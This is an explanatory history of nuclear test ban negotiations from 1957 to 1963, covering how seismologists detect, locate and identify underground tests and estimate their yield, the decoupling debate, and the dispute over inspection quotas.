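# Nuclear test ban treaties and how seismic detection limits set their scope

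## How an underground nuclear test is detected and told from an earthquake

Nuclear test ban treaties are agreements between governments to give up some or all test explosions of nuclear weapons. Weapon designers use these explosions to check whether new designs work, so a ban can slow weapons development. A ban on tests in the open air also stops radioactive fallout. Governments negotiated over such bans, on and off, from 1958 to 1996. Much of the argument was about seismology, the study of earthquakes, because an underground explosion shakes the Earth in much the way a small earthquake does. According to a common account, the limits of detection decided which tests the treaties banned, and people who argue about limits on AI development now use that account as a precedent. Judging the account requires knowing what seismologists can record and what they can infer from the record.

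The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, bans underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force.

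### Why underground tests are the hard case

A nuclear explosion in the open air leaves plenty to find. It scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, and it sends out radio waves, sound, and a flash of light that satellites can record. Very little of the energy goes into sound, but according to the National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, experience from past tests shows how loud an explosion of a given yield will be, and arrays of pressure sensors on the ground can record it. Water carries sound so well that the Office of Technology Assessment, in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), expected the sensors already in place for tracking submarines to pick up any explosion at sea. (The office was a research agency of the US Congress.)

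If a nuclear bomb explodes deep enough underground, the rock contains the debris and light. The United States first achieved this on 19 September 1957 with RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. An outside observer can detect little from a contained test except seismic waves.

An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second and vaporises the rock around it. A shock wave crushes the rock further out, weakening as it spreads until it only squeezes the rock, which then springs back. This motion travels on through the Earth as seismic waves. The fastest are P-waves, pulses of compression that pass through the deep interior much as sound passes through air. S-waves travel at about half the speed and shake the rock at right angles to their path. Surface waves are slower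 still and spread along the ground.

The waves a seismometer records depend heavily on its distance from the source. Within about 2,000 kilometres, seismologists use regional waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and the rock just below it. Farther out, they use teleseismic waves, which have passed through the deep interior or travelled a long way along the surface. P-waves are weak or missing in a shadow zone between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the source, because a layer hundreds of kilometres down spreads them out.

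To get regional recordings of tests across the Soviet Union, the United States needed stations on Soviet soil, and therefore Soviet consent. It could make teleseismic recordings without consent, using distant seismometers. Diplomats call this kind of monitoring, which a state can do from outside another state's territory and which also includes satellites, national technical means. Teleseismic signals are also simpler to interpret, and they proved adequate for monitoring the large underground tests that followed the 1963 treaty. Signals from small tests, however, may be too weak to record from so far away.

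### Detection and location

Monitoring has four steps: detecting a signal, locating the event that caused it, identifying the event as an explosion or something else, and estimating the yield. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next.

Background noise, rather than the sensitivity of the instrument, usually limits what a modern seismometer can detect. The instrument can register a ground movement about as small as the spacing between atoms, but wind, surf and traffic shake the ground all the time and hide smaller signals. Seismologists reduce the noise by lowering instruments into boreholes about 100 metres deep. They also build arrays, which are clusters of seismometers a few kilometres across. A wave from a distant event reaches the sensors in a predictable order, so the analyst can shift the recordings in time until the signals line up and then add them together. The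 noise differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels out. In July 1985 an array in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times above the noise, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Office of Technology Assessment's study.

Every network has a detection limit, a size below which it cannot reliably record an event. Seismologists express this limit as a magnitude, a measure of an event's size based on the waves it sends out. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means ground motion ten times as large for waves of the same period. The limit also depends on how probable detection must be. The Office of Technology Assessment cautiously calculated that a network of a dozen or so arrays, all outside the Soviet Union, would have a 90 percent chance of recording any Soviet event of magnitude 3.5 or more at four or more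 stations.

Four stations matter because a wiggle on one record is weak evidence of a particular event. After RAINIER, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American test programme, announced that the signals had reached a distance of only 400 kilometres. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. But as Richards and Zavales point out, that record contained many wiggles of about the same size in a single day. Around ten earthquakes a day, worldwide, send out waves comparable to RAINIER's. Analysts must first work out which wiggles at which stations came from the same event, a task seismologists call association.

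To locate an event, analysts solve for its latitude, longitude, depth and time. These four unknowns require at least four measurements, usually the P-wave's arrival times at four stations. Analysts guess a location, calculate when the waves should have arrived, and adjust the guess until the calculated times match the observed ones as closely as possible. A simpler method uses the gap between the arrivals of the P-wave and the slower S-wave, which grows with distance, like the gap between lightning and thunder. The gap gives the event's distance from each station, which defines a circle on the map, and the event lies where the circles from three stations cross.

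Calculating where and how deep an event occurred requires knowing how fast the waves travel, and the speed varies from region to region. On 10 December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton explosion named GNOME in salt in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it, but the calculated position was wrong. The true site lay outside the 200 square kilometres around that position, the area that Soviet negotiators had proposed opening to inspectors after a suspicious event. The calculated depth was about 130 kilometres, which would have implied an earthquake, but the bomb had gone off some 350 metres down. Seismologists can correct for regional differences in wave speed, but they need well-recorded events at known positions to derive the corrections, and a region where nobody has tested may have none.

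### Identification

Even after locating a seismic event correctly, seismologists still have to determine what caused it. In March 2003, seismometers recorded a disturbance near Lop Nor, a dried-up lake in western China where the government had tested nuclear weapons. According to Science News, forensic seismologists needed to establish immediately what it was.

Depth and location are enough to identify more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes. An event far below the reach of any drill is an earthquake. The deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 took place about 2.5 kilometres down, and hardly any holes go below 10 kilometres, so the Office of Technology Assessment set 15 kilometres as a safe dividing line. An event under the ocean floor is also an earthquake if it produces no sound in the water.

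For the remaining events, which are shallow and on land, seismologists rely on the difference between an explosion and a slipping fault. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, moving rock outward in some directions and inward in others, so the first movement is up at some stations and down at others. Seismologists plot these movements on a diagram and shade the upward directions black. According to the earth science magazine Eos, an explosion blackens the whole diagram, whereas an earthquake leaves part of it white.

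This test worked poorly in practice. Noise often hides the first movement, especially for small events, so seismologists cannot tell whether the trace went up or down. A clear downward movement shows that the event was an earthquake, but upward movements at every station do not prove an explosion, because the downward ones may have occurred where there were no stations. Comparing the strength of the surface waves with that of the P-waves works much better, but seismologists established this too late to affect the negotiations that ended in 1963.

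Identifying a seismic event as a nuclear test or an earthquake takes a clearer signal than detecting it, so the magnitude limit for identification is higher. In *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of its 1988 study, the Office of Technology Assessment put the gap at roughly half a magnitude unit. The network of arrays outside the Soviet Union that could detect events down to magnitude 3.5 could thus identify them only down to about 4.0. Smaller tests also have to be distinguished from more earthquakes. Worldwide, about 950 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 5, about 7,500 reach magnitude 4, and about 59,000 reach magnitude 3.

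Chemical explosions are a separate difficulty because, like nuclear ones, they are small, concentrated sources and produce similar waves. In the 1980s about 20 American mines commonly set off blasts of around 0.2 kilotons. Mining companies usually fire such a blast as a rapid series of small charges, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the signal, but a signal without that pattern may still come from a chemical explosion. The similarity hardly matters for ordinary tests above one kiloton, because industrial explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons happened less than once a year. It matters more if a state muffles a larger test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling.

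### Estimating the yield

A treaty that bans every nuclear explosion does not depend on this last step. A treaty with a 150-kiloton limit does, and the evidence is again the magnitude. Seismologists take explosions of known yield, plot magnitude against the logarithm of the yield, and fit a line:

m = a + b log Y

For the Nevada Test Site, Richards and Zavales quote a formula that the seismologist John Murphy reported in 1981, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The two constants come from the data. For a magnitude of 4.75, subtracting 3.92 leaves 0.83, and dividing that by 0.81 gives 1.02. Ten to the power of 1.02 is a little over 10, so the explosion was about 10 kilotons. A later Nevada formula, m = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y, which the National Research Council cites in *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear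 Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives nearly the same yield.

Because the formula is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. The National Research Council reports that magnitudes from different stations for the same event typically scatter by at least 0.3 units, even after corrections for each station's peculiarities. Adding 0.3 to the magnitude in the example raises the yield given by Murphy's formula from 10 kilotons to about 25. Averaging over many stations reduces this error, but few stations detect small events.

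Averaging does not correct for the effects of rock. Hard, wet rock transmits an explosion's energy better than dry, porous rock does, and hot rock deep below a test site weakens the seismic waves as they leave. Because of these effects and deliberate muffling, explosions of the same magnitude can differ in yield by a factor of about ten. A formula for estimating yield from magnitude at one test site may therefore be inaccurate at another. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed American overestimates of Soviet yields on neglect of such differences.

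### What inspectors add

In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit the place of a suspicious event, where they can look for evidence that seismic waves do not carry. The most important is radioactive residue, which separates a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. The ground may also have sunk or cracked above the cavity that the explosion left. Inspection does not replace seismology, however. The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network of the 1996 treaty, notes in *Seismic monitoring* that analysts must locate the event before anyone can mark out an area to inspect. A location error like the one with GNOME would have sent inspectors to the wrong stretch of desert.

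The Soviet government objected that inspections would help American espionage. The objection had some substance, because a closed state gives up more than an open one when it admits foreigners. American newspapers already reported much of what an inspector might notice on the way to a site in Nevada, but the equivalent information about Kazakhstan was not public. The same secrecy made Western governments want inspections badly, because they believed that a society as restricted as the Soviet one could hide a test programme and that the United States could not. Both concerns were reasonable given what each side knew, which helps explain why more seismological data did not settle either.

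### How much doubt is acceptable

Seismologists can estimate the probability that a network will record and identify a given event, which is the network's monitoring capability. Verification includes both gathering the evidence and judging whether it is good enough. That judgment depends on what a government hopes to gain from the treaty and what it fears from a violation.

About 180 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred on Soviet land each year, and the network of arrays outside the Soviet Union would have left about 18 of them unidentified by routine seismic methods. In *Identifying Seismic Events*, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a government planning a secret test of that size would therefore face a nine-in-ten chance that the network would identify it. An opponent of a treaty could instead count the 18 unidentified earthquakes as possible bombs. The office's argument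 is the better guide to how a cautious cheater would behave, at least if the cheater has not muffled the explosion. It does not establish whether a government should tolerate a one-in-ten chance of missing a test.

The office compared a test ban to a treaty that keeps two parties on opposite banks of a frozen river. Whether either party crosses depends on how thin the ice is, how deep the water is, and how much there is to gain on the far bank. Seismologists can measure the ice, which stands for the chance of being caught, but not the consequences of being caught or the value of a secret test.

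Detection capability alone therefore doesn't determine whether a treaty is verifiable. According to the *Executive Summary*, some explosions will always be too small for seismologists to monitor with confidence, but a government could still consider a total ban adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed whatever an opponent might learn from tests that small. Richards and Zavales think that test ban debates have confused capability with verifiability from the beginning, because governments kept asking technical experts whether a monitoring system was acceptable, though the experts were trained only to say how well it would work.

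## 1957 to 1960: scientists are asked what a test ban could police

The demand for a test ban grew out of fear of fallout. In 1954 the American bomb BRAVO exploded with a yield of 15 megatons (15,000 kilotons). Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan later that year. Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 Nobel Prize in chemistry, predicted that more people would die of cancer if open-air tests continued. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, replied that smoking shortened lives far more.

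In the RAINIER test of September 1957, the rock contained the debris from an underground nuclear explosion, and fallout was no reason to ban tests contained in this way. Livermore, the California laboratory that ran the test, had taken up underground testing partly because it had waited up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. Some officials soon expected a treaty to allow underground testing. According to *Notes from USAEC Meetings*, a summary of the Atomic Energy Commission's minutes, commissioner Willard Libby urged his colleagues on 9 April 1958 to speed up underground testing in case an agreement banned everything else. A week later he said that underground tests in Nevada might become the only ones the United States could conduct. At that time, American and Soviet scientists had not yet met to discuss what a monitoring network could do.

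The United States wanted a monitoring system before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union generally wanted tests to stop at once. In April 1958 a US government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union and mobile inspection teams could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel had data from only one such explosion, RAINIER. The Soviet government, which had just finished a long series of tests, had already announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower called this a gimmick but proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter but agreed to the meeting in May.

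Eisenhower had described the experts' work as "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". As Richards and Zavales point out, Soviet officials took this to mean that a ban would follow once the experts had settled the details, while American officials thought the experts would find out whether a ban was possible.

### Three designs for a network

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told the American delegates that their job was purely technical. But nobody told them how much risk of undetected cheating the United States would accept, as Jacobson and Stein point out in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), so they could not say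 how good a detection network had to be. The Soviet government put a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, on its delegation.

The experts found underground explosions much harder to monitor than explosions in the air or at sea, and the underground ones determined how many monitoring posts the network needed. The Western scientists accepted only first motion, the direction of the first P-wave movement, as a way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, because they considered other methods unproven. They wanted a clear reading at five stations, which made the network large.

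Yevgeni Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air. Existing seismic stations would help with underground tests. The Western scientists objected that a station's staff could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires to reverse the recorded first motion. They estimated, according to Jacobson and Stein, that Fedorov's posts alone would detect and identify 5 percent of underground explosions of 1 kiloton, 50 percent of those of 5 kilotons, and 90 percent of those of 20 kilotons.

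Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 percent of explosions at 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts. Fedorov made clear that his government would not accept such a system. Sir William Penney, who led the British scientists, then presented a network designed for 5 kilotons. It had 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. It would identify about 90 percent of the earthquakes whose signals were as strong as those of a 5-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those whose signals matched a 1-kiloton explosion. Both delegations agreed to recommend a similar system.

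Penney's network would still leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that analysts could not tell from explosions of about 5 kilotons. To settle one of these cases, inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles (roughly 100 to 200 square kilometres), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

The figure of 5 kilotons was therefore a compromise about the number of posts, not a limit of seismology. The experts had a network design that could detect 1 kiloton, but the Soviet government would not host that many posts. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an internal account that the CIA later released, Scoville recounts that the Soviet delegates themselves had asked for sensitivity down to 1 kiloton, while the Western delegates had suggested 5. He concluded that the Soviet government had no plan to test in secret, since a government with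 such a plan would have welcomed the less sensitive network. The request is reasonable evidence about Soviet intentions in 1958, but the Soviet delegates also wanted few foreign observers on their soil and never explained how to combine that with such high sensitivity.

James Fisk, who led the American delegation, asked Washington whether Penney's system carried an acceptable risk, and got no answer. He suggested that the report list all three designs with their strengths and weaknesses, but Fedorov insisted on a single design. The final report concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, with certain capabilities and limitations. The public mostly remembered that it was feasible. Every seismic estimate in the report relied heavily on data from RAINIER. The experts had no test data on explosions at very high altitude and declined to recommend any system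 for detecting them. On 22 August Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year from that date.

### HARDTACK II changes the estimates

In the weeks before the negotiations opened, the United States hurried through the HARDTACK II test series in Nevada. Only two of its underground explosions, LOGAN (5 kilotons) and BLANCA (19 kilotons), gave seismic records good enough to check the experts' work. American seismologists drew two conclusions from these records, both unwelcome to supporters of a ban.

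RAINIER's seismic signal had been weaker than the experts thought. They had used a magnitude of 4.25, averaged from seven stations. When those stations recorded LOGAN and BLANCA, they gave higher readings than other stations did, which suggested that their RAINIER readings had also been too high. Three more stations at similar distances had not registered RAINIER, and the analysts had left them out of the average. The corrected magnitude was 4.06. An explosion of a given yield therefore produced a signal only about 60 percent as strong as the experts had assumed. Since small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, analysts would have many more earthquakes to confuse with such an explosion.

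The other conclusion concerned first motion. The experts had assumed that analysts could read its direction if it was twice as large as the background noise. The new records suggested that it had to be three times as large.

Senior officials discussed the results on 30 December 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a group of seismologists had concluded that the experts' statements about 5 kilotons applied more closely to 20 kilotons. Fisk said that the ability to identify explosions had changed, but the ability to detect them hardly had. He added that further tests could raise or lower the estimates.

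The evidence for such a large revision was thin. The correction to RAINIER's magnitude was 0.19, with a margin of error of ±0.4. Jacobson and Stein report that the scientists who first briefed the negotiators in Geneva thought the difference lay within experimental error. All three explosions were at one site, in one kind of rock. But the governments had treated the experts' figures as settled, so even a modest correction had large political effects.

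The Atomic Energy Commission drew the broadest lesson, that detection alone should decide a treaty's scope. It wanted the government to adopt the principle that "only those tests which are detectable and identifiable are to be prohibited", and to start with a treaty on tests in the atmosphere. The principle also suited the commission because it exempted underground tests, and the commission wanted to go on testing. In April, months before HARDTACK II, Libby had complained that the commission was getting little support for its view that American testing should not stop completely.

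Eisenhower's science advisers gave the same meeting a longer list of choices. The negotiators could improve the network, use inspections more effectively, or permit underground tests below some threshold. The advisers wrote that the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 20 kilotons, depending on the purpose of the agreement and how much risk the government would accept, and that the network's capabilities alone did not determine it. A 20-kiloton threshold would be easy to police but would allow a great deal of weapons development. Lowering it to 1 kiloton would prevent most of that development, but with a much larger risk of cheating. The advisers also warned that a ban confined to the atmosphere would probably do little to slow weapons development in the long run. Their account was better than the commission's because the commission left no room for a judgement about risk.

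The United States presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959. Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to reopen the experts' report and accused the Americans of wanting an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. Two Soviet scientists correctly wrote in *Pravda* that the change in RAINIER's magnitude was within the limits of experimental accuracy.

### Romney's estimate and what was wrong with it

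On 28 January 1959, Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis of the new data, told a Senate subcommittee that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The experts had expected 20 to 100. Richards and Zavales report that 100 to 500 of Romney's total would occur in the Soviet Union and China, though Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number for the two countries was about zero.

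Three of Romney's inputs were wrong. He estimated that about 20,000 earthquakes a year, worldwide, had a magnitude of 4 or more, whereas the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought that even a dense network like Penney's could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5. Seismologists now expect to reach 3 to 3.5 with fewer stations. And he apparently converted yield to magnitude with this formula:

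m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

Romney's formula gives a magnitude of about 4.37 for a 5-kiloton explosion, while Murphy's 1981 formula for Nevada gives about 4.49. Romney was therefore comparing the explosion with slightly weaker earthquakes than Murphy's formula would suggest, and weaker earthquakes are more common.

All three errors made the problem look harder than it was, but to different degrees. The difference between the two formulas adds only about 30 percent to the number of earthquakes. The earthquake count itself was too high by a factor of almost three. The network's detection limit was too high by one unit of magnitude, a factor of ten in signal size. If an event must be about half a unit larger to be identified than to be detected, a network that detects events at magnitude 3 to 3.5 can identify them at 3.5 to 4. A 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada, at about 4.5, is well above that.

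Romney had three explosions to work from and few good earthquake records, and nothing here shows that he was dishonest. But the senators heard a range of numbers, and a range can seem to cover all the uncertainty even when the true answer lies far outside it.

The Soviet government agreed to discuss the data only in November 1959, when scientists from both sides met again in Geneva and disagreed about almost everything. The Americans averaged all their readings and gave BLANCA a magnitude of 4.8. The Soviet scientists excluded readings from the shadow zone, where P-waves are weak, and got 5.1. They also objected that the American seismometers did not meet the specifications the experts had set in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing seismometer, American or Soviet, met them.

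Each side then fitted its own line to the data, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998). Romney, using a different formula from the one above, proposed M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet scientists proposed M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y. For a 1-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the Americans predicted a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet scientists 4.2. This gap of about half a unit greatly changed the estimated number of competing earthquakes. The Americans expected 25,000 a year worldwide, while the Soviet scientists first said 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000.

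The 1981 formula for Nevada gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a 1-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. Modern earthquake counts imply that roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year reach that size, close to the 10,000 that the Conference of Experts estimated in 1958, before either side revised the number in its own favour.

Barth notes that every scientist at the talks took his own country's side on these questions, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. He found no sign in the records that anyone was arguing in bad faith. The data were loose enough to support either reading, so even honest experts could not have told their governments where the detection limit lay.

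### The Berkner panel

At the end of December 1958 the White House asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner, who ran a consortium of research universities, whether the Geneva network could recover its lost capability without more manned posts. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the Geneva design relied mainly on first motion, but surface waves could also be used to identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Replacing the ten seismometers at each post with a hundred would make signals stand out from the noise about twice as well. Small unmanned stations, 170 kilometres apart, could fill the gaps between posts in earthquake regions. The panel's later report estimated that these stations could help identify 98 percent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton.

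Jacobson and Stein reproduce the panel's estimates of how many earthquakes on land, worldwide, would remain unidentified each year:

| Network | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva network, as estimated in August 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| Geneva network, after HARDTACK II | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Geneva network with available improvements | 300 | 40 | 15 |

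Better equipment would restore much of the lost capability, though not all of it at 5 kilotons. At 20 kilotons, only 15 doubtful earthquakes would remain worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. The panel also recommended spending much more on seismology, which led to a research programme named VELA.

### The big hole

While the panel was at work, American scientists found a more serious difficulty, which was that a country might be able to hide tests from the Geneva network. Teller opposed a test ban and had asked scientists at Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, to look for ways to evade the network. Their early ideas included setting off a bomb inside a container that would expand like a lung. In January 1959 Albert Latter of RAND proposed a more convincing method called decoupling, in which a bomb is set off in a large underground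 cavity to weaken its seismic signal.

Latter proposed a cavity so large that the pressure reaching its walls would be too low to crush the rock. The rock would give slightly and spring back, and much less of the energy would go into seismic waves. Bethe had told the Conference of Experts that a cavity would not muffle an explosion. Latter found no mistake in Bethe's calculations but concluded that they did not apply to a cavity this large, and Bethe accepted the argument.

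Latter calculated that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. That would lower the magnitude by about 2.5 units, so a 10-kiloton explosion in Nevada would register at about 2.3 instead of 4.75. In theory, a 300-kiloton explosion could pass for a 1-kiloton one. But decoupling 10 kilotons by the full factor would require a spherical cavity about 110 metres across and 900 metres underground, and 300 kilotons would require about thirty times that volume. Many scientists doubted that anyone could dig such a cavity, let alone in secret.

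The Berkner panel's published findings mentioned only a reduction by a factor of ten or more. Richards and Zavales treat this as a less pessimistic estimate than Latter's. Jacobson and Stein call it grossly misleading, because Latter had given the panel his figure of 300 and Bethe, a member, had suggested 700. The published figure was a minimum, so it did not contradict Latter's, but a reader in 1959 had no reason to guess that the private estimates were at least thirty times higher. The government kept Latter's paper secret until the autumn, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Opponents of a ban therefore argued in public about the HARDTACK II data, although they were more worried about cavities, and supporters could not respond to the argument about cavities because they had not heard it.

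In the summer of 1959, British scientists set off small charges of TNT in cavities, and their results seemed to agree with the theory that a cavity would muffle the seismic signal. In March 1960, American scientists compared larger chemical explosions in Project COWBOY and found that cavities did muffle the signal, but by less than the predicted factor of 300. Other studies found that engineers could make large cavities in underground salt by dissolving it with water. This work made decoupling plausible enough for negotiators to take seriously, though it did not show that a government could decouple a nuclear weapon of useful size without anyone noticing the preparations.

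Bethe and Latter explained the theory to the Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. Bethe recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned", since the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a huge scale. One Soviet scientist argued that a cavity would have essentially no effect, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet delegation eventually accepted the theory as valid on paper but insisted that nobody had shown it would work. Their suspicion of Latter's motives was understandable, as he had published a book with Teller against a test ban. But Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, also defended the physics, which their suspicion did not address.

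### Eisenhower's two offers

Eisenhower twice tried to limit a treaty to tests that a network could police. On 13 April 1959 he proposed banning only "policeable" tests, meaning those in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres. The Atomic Energy Commission had asked for something similar the previous December. The ban would have prevented most fallout while allowing weapons development to continue underground.

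Khrushchev rejected the offer, complaining that the United States would go on testing underground and in space, which was indeed the likely effect. He also claimed that all tests could be policed, but no network under consideration at the time could have done this. Even the most optimistic design of 1958, with 650 posts, would have missed some 1-kiloton explosions.

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a broader ban, covering tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space out to the distance at which monitors could detect them, and underground tests of seismic magnitude 4.75 or more. American officials believed that this magnitude corresponded to an ordinary Nevada explosion of about 20 kilotons. The true figure was about 10, and much less at the site where the Soviet Union later tested. Under the proposal, the two sides would do joint research aimed at lowering the threshold,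 and the Soviet Union would admit inspectors about twenty times a year.

The American proposal set its limit by magnitude rather than yield. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, this avoided the problem that explosions of equal yield send out different signals in different rocks and in large cavities. A decoupled explosion of 50 kilotons would break a treaty with a 20-kiloton limit, and analysts might never know. Under the American proposal, the same explosion would be legal if its magnitude stayed below 4.75. The ban would cover what seismometers could measure, so by definition it had no hidden violations of this kind. However, a state able to dig big cavities could go on testing large weapons.

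The Soviet delegation at first rejected a treaty in stages, but on 19 March it accepted a ban on underground tests at magnitude 4.75 or above, together with the joint research. It asked that the treaty also cover all tests in space, however far away, and that both sides promise a moratorium on underground tests below the threshold for the four or five years of research. It did not accept the American formula for inspections and wanted the two governments to settle the number of inspections by political agreement.

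The moratorium greatly changed the bargain because the two governments would also promise to refrain from tests below the treaty's threshold that the network could not identify. After meeting Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, Eisenhower agreed to a moratorium in principle, provided that the parties first signed the treaty, fixed the number of inspections and agreed on the research. The Soviet government accepted this approach. Both sides were therefore willing to add a temporary ban that they could not fully check, even in the negotiation that tied scope most closely to seismology.

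The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how long the moratorium should last, how many inspections to allow and who would run the network. The United States and Britain wanted international staff and decisions by majority vote, while the Soviet Union wanted control over anything that happened inside its borders. It also wanted no inspections during the first phase of building the posts, which would probably last four years. The number of posts was a smaller problem. In May 1960 the United States asked for 21 on Soviet territory, and the Soviet delegation offered 15.

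Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev were due to discuss the moratorium and the inspections at a summit in Paris in May 1960. Early that month, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk. The summit collapsed, the scientists planning the joint research went home without a report, and the treaty negotiations made no further progress while Eisenhower was president.

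## 1961 to 1963: the inspection quota dispute and the exclusion of underground tests

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly because he feared that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Over the next two years the negotiations narrowed to a dispute about how many visits a year foreign inspectors could make to the sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union. By April 1963 the United States and Britain wanted seven visits, and the Soviet Union would allow at most three. That August the three governments signed a treaty that required no inspections, because it did not cover underground tests.

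### Where the numbers came from

The American quota began as a percentage. Richards and Zavales report that in February 1960 American officials had in mind inspecting about 30 percent of the events that the network could not identify, which they thought would be enough to deter cheating. They expected this to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors chose among the unidentified events at random, a single secret test would have a 30 percent chance of being inspected, and a series of five would have an 83 percent chance of at least one inspection.

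The number of inspections under the rule depended on the network of control posts. In 1960, Richard Latter estimated the number for a congressional committee, counting only events of magnitude 4.75 or more. With 21 posts in the Soviet Union and others only in the United States and Britain, he expected 53 Soviet events a year to remain unidentified, which meant 16 inspections. Posts throughout the world would reduce the inspections to 8. Adding just four more posts in the Soviet Union instead would reduce them to 6. Jacobson and Stein remark that these figures differed greatly from those American delegates were using.

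| Date | Government | Inspections a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | United States | 20 | about 30 percent of unidentified events |
| By March 1961 | Soviet Union | 3 | political judgement |
| November 1961 | Soviet Union | none | each country's own seismometers are enough |
| By August 1962 | United States | 12 to 20 | one for every five unidentified events |
| November 1962 | United States | 8 to 10 | new seismic research |
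| December 1962 | Soviet Union | 2 to 3 | a concession to reach agreement |
| By April 1963 | United States | 7 | new research, but no formula |

The Soviet quota of three inspections was never based on a formula, and the Soviet government withdrew it when relations worsened in 1961. On 28 August, Arthur Dean, Kennedy's chief negotiator, offered to drop the magnitude threshold and ban all underground tests if the Soviet Union accepted more posts or more inspections. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, ending a moratorium of almost three years. Its next proposal, in November, included no inspections.

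American officials used more than one formula to justify their figure of 20 inspections. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, an introduction to declassified documents, Burr and Montford (2003) describe it as a 20 percent sample of unidentified events, not 30 percent. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained the range of 12 to 20 in the same way. Soviet scientists had claimed that there were at most 60 unidentified events a year, which would mean 12 inspections, and if there were 100 the United States would want 20. Twenty inspections would cover 30 percent of about 67 events, or 20 percent of 100. Officials may have revised their count of events when they changed the percentage, but it seems more likely that they settled on 20 first and then found reasons for it.

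In 1962 American seismologists working on the VELA research programme found that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes than they had thought. The earlier estimates were extrapolated from the records of just two years, 1932 and 1936. Better data lowered the estimate for shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40, and the estimate for those above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170. Inspecting one in five of the 40 larger earthquakes would require eight inspections a year, so the American request for 8 to 10 had some basis in seismology.

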